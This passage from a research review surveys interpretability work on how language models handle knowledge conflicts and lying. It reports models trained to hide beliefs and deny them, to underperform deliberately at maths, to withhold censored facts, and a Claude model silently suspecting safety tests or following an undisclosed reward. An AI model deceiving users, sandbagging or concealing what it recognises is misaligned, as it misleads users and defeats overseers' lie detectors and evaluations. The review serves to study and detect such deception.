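*B* compares the probabilities of refutation words and support words, so wording that makes both more likely mostly cancels out. In layers 22 to 26, *B* was between 1.4 and 1.7 when the sources disagreed, meaning refutation words were about 25 to 50 times as probable as support words. When the sources agreed, it was about −1.6 in most of these layers. The sign of *B* correctly classified 18 of 20 conflicts and 17 of 20 agreements. *B* was also 0.6 to 1.0 higher for false beliefs than for true ones.

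However, the claims in the conflict prompts were true, and the model often called them false because the last source had denied them. On these prompts, *B* seems to follow the answer the model is about to give, as the probes trained only on allies did in Jayabahu's game. The researchers also chose this measure after seeing the original ones fail, and they made no interventions. They recommend keeping the measure unchanged and testing it on new items and a second model.

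### Proposed lists of strategies

Researchers could test whether all models share a small set of strategies by deriving categories from some models and then, without changing them, counting how many cases in other models fit none. Several works propose short lists of categories, but they classify something other than the mechanisms that resolve a knowledge conflict.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines a related question in 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It proposes two routes by which activations come to indicate whether a generated answer is correct. One route draws on the exact words of the question, and the other on the answer itself. To separate them, the researchers blocked attention to the key question words and checked whether a probe's prediction changed, then tested the distinction again by patching tokens. However, the models were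 answering ordinary questions, and the routes explain what a probe can read from the activations, not what determines whether a model gives a true answer or a prescribed one.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) names three "suppression strategies" for cases in which a misleading hint influences a reasoning model. The researchers identified them by reading more than 60 cases from six model-hint combinations. In the most common type, the model works out the correct answer in its written reasoning, notes that the hint is wrong and decides to follow it anyway, but mentions none of this in its final reply. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning sometimes included a plan to avoid saying that an option was false. These types describe what the text leaves out, and one internal mechanism could produce all three.

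*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) categorises the outcome of an argument by whether the model moves towards the opposing claim, moves further away from it, or does not move. The study tested four models on 12 health claims, varying the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large trial. Models hardly moved on clearly false claims and often moved towards the opposing claim on exaggerated ones, but none consistently moved further away.

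Qi and Lerman also suggest that persuasion goes with different kinds of uncertainty in different models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the size of the persuasion effect correlated significantly with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty in its output probabilities (0.18), but not with how much that certainty changed (0.12). In Llama-3.3-70B, it correlated significantly with the change (0.19) but not with the gap (0.04). A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and the two Qwen figures are so close that they are weak evidence of a stronger link to one kind of uncertainty. The three types of disagreement that Liu and colleagues describe have an even narrower basis, because they come from ordinary errors in two older models.

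### From instructed lies to trained ones

Instructed lying is convenient to study because the prompt determines when a model lies. The lies that most concern safety researchers would come from a model's training instead. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the two kinds of lying.

For instructed lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, together with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters:

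- The *Apollo probe* learns to separate activations recorded under honest and deceptive system prompts.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.
- The *unrelated-questions* detector asks 50 other yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- A second language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the written reasoning and the reply.

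All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This shows that instructed lies leave a detectable trace in many models. It doesn't show that the models lie in the same way, because Cooney and colleagues trained the probes and the unrelated-questions detector separately for each model.

To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues needed models that believed the opposite of what they said. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it or learn the reply as a reflex. They found little evidence of hidden beliefs in seven existing families of models trained to deceive, so they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman. When it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine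 forms. When the user asked about gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no such information.

The models also acted on these beliefs in unfamiliar situations. Among models with a belief about gender, one Qwen version used it in 60% of new cases and the other in 78%. Models trained to underperform at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

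The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: instructed lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
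| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro reached 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, although its balanced accuracy is not. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling something a lie, so some of the probe's failure comes from a threshold that didn't suit the new models.

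The two tests differ in more than training. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through a system prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method still performed near chance. Only the Did-You-Lie probe kept its accuracy, at 0.85, so only its drop in accuracy on the trained model is good evidence that training itself made lies harder to detect.

The other two detectors may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. In the trivia test, honest and false replies follow different system prompts, so a detector could separate them by the instruction alone. That wouldn't work in the gender test, where the same system prompt precedes both the lies about gender and the honest answers to questions about things like age. The same concern applies to mechanisms found by comparing honest and lying prompts, since the attention heads may carry an instruction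 that a model trained to lie never receives.

These results don't establish that trained lies use a different mechanism. The 13 models learned from transcripts that a base model had produced under a system prompt, so their lies may still resemble instructed ones. All 13 also come from two closely related models. Deception that develops some other way could look different from both trained and instructed lies.

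### Facts that models learned to withhold

Some conflicts arise without researchers designing them. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and the models sometimes respond with refusals or falsehoods. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied this behavior in Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model. The prompt asks a plain question, so any tendency to answer falsely comes from the weights.

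Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 for testing. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied more than 1,500 facts for comparison, and another model checked them. Qwen sometimes gave the correct facts, which the researchers take as evidence that it knows them. This standard is looser than the MASK benchmark's, which counts a model as having no belief if its answers are inconsistent.

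Other techniques elicited more of Qwen's knowledge. The model answered more truthfully when its prompt contained 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, when the researchers fine-tuned it on general examples of honesty, and when they had it continue plain text without the chat template. The strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, though none removed every falsehood.

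The result without a template resembles a finding in *Can LLMs Lie?*, where Llama-3.1-8B needed processing at the template tokens to lie. But the plain-text prompt also introduced an "Unbiased AI" and asked Qwen to continue with the Unbiased AI's answer, so the new role may have mattered more than the missing tokens. Patching at the template tokens could separate the two effects.

Qwen was also good at judging whether its own replies were false, almost matching an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well, so falsehoods that a model was trained to tell are not always hard to detect. Qwen's falsehoods concern public facts, like the statements used to train truth probes, while the models in *Did you lie?* mostly denied things about themselves or the user. Qwen might also recognise the style of a censored reply without using the fact that the reply contradicts.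 The study shows that facts a model withholds can remain accessible, but doesn't identify which components withhold them.

### What researchers know about frontier models

For the most capable commercial models, most of the internal evidence comes from their developers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic has used on Claude. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a text description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

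‖*h* − rebuild(describe(*h*))‖²

A description that captures more of the activation's content should allow a better reconstruction. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in activations. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially when the themes recur over several tokens.

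In one example, which is loosely a knowledge conflict, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The system prompt told Claude to report results accurately, but it answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeted one for numbers ending in 92. This fits source competition, since the model's own calculation prevailed over the result in the text. References to deception didn't appear until Claude gave its answer, which the researchers interpret as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to conceal it.

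The method can also reveal information that Claude doesn't state. In a safety test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, the description of one activation referred to the situation as a "constructed scenario", though Claude's reply never mentioned this suspicion. The researchers then checked 16 evaluations for signs that Claude recognised a test. In ten of them, the descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced the suspicion. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards recognising tests and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, so it seems to track something real, though it doesn't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test.

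Some causal evidence also comes from an experiment in which a user asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered Claude along the difference between them. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and steering along a random direction had less effect. The experiment tested a conflict between instructions rather than a case where Claude says something false.

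Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers could use them to study instructed lies. They could check whether the autoencoders' descriptions mention "Canberra" before a model writes "Sydney", and whether editing that word changes the answer.

### The eight cases compared

In this table, causal evidence is strong if changing a few components reverses most answers, moderate if the effect is partial or indirect, and weak if the intervention fails or could easily work for another reason.

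| Case | Account it best supports | Models tested | Causal evidence | Main rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word | Answer suppression | Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-7B | Strong in Llama 2: Wang and colleagues reproduced the suppression with a few dozen of 1,057 components | The components form several mechanisms, some of which follow a cruder rule |
| Instructed lie: components | Late override, with the false answer forming at later tokens | Mainly Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | Strong for some topics and wordings | The heads carry any unusual instruction, not lying in particular |
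| Instructed lie: truth direction | Changed truth representation | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B; also Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B | Weak: the same heads affect the rotation and the answer | The truth signal stays fixed while an answer signal grows |
| Ally-and-rival game | Late override or bypass, since the true bit stays readable | Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Weak: steering had little or inconsistent effect | The probe reads a copy of the bit from the prompt |
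| Wrong user | Late override when judging a claim; source competition when choosing an answer | Twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the largest internal study | Moderate: silencing heads had opposite effects in two models | The signal represents rejecting a claim, not its falsity |
| Contradictory document | Source competition | GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and others, mostly up to 13 billion parameters | Moderate: rescaling heads shifts answers, but their roles vary with the prompt | The text weakens recall instead of only outweighing it |
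| Character with false beliefs | Bypass | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo | Moderate: Ghosh removed truth directions and most of the character's effect remained | Truth information survives in other dimensions |
| Task built on a false claim | Late override, tentatively | Qwen3.5-9B; Gemma-3-27B for summaries | Weak: steering restores some corrections or faithful summaries | Steering weakens the user's instructions or removes the signal that the claim is false |
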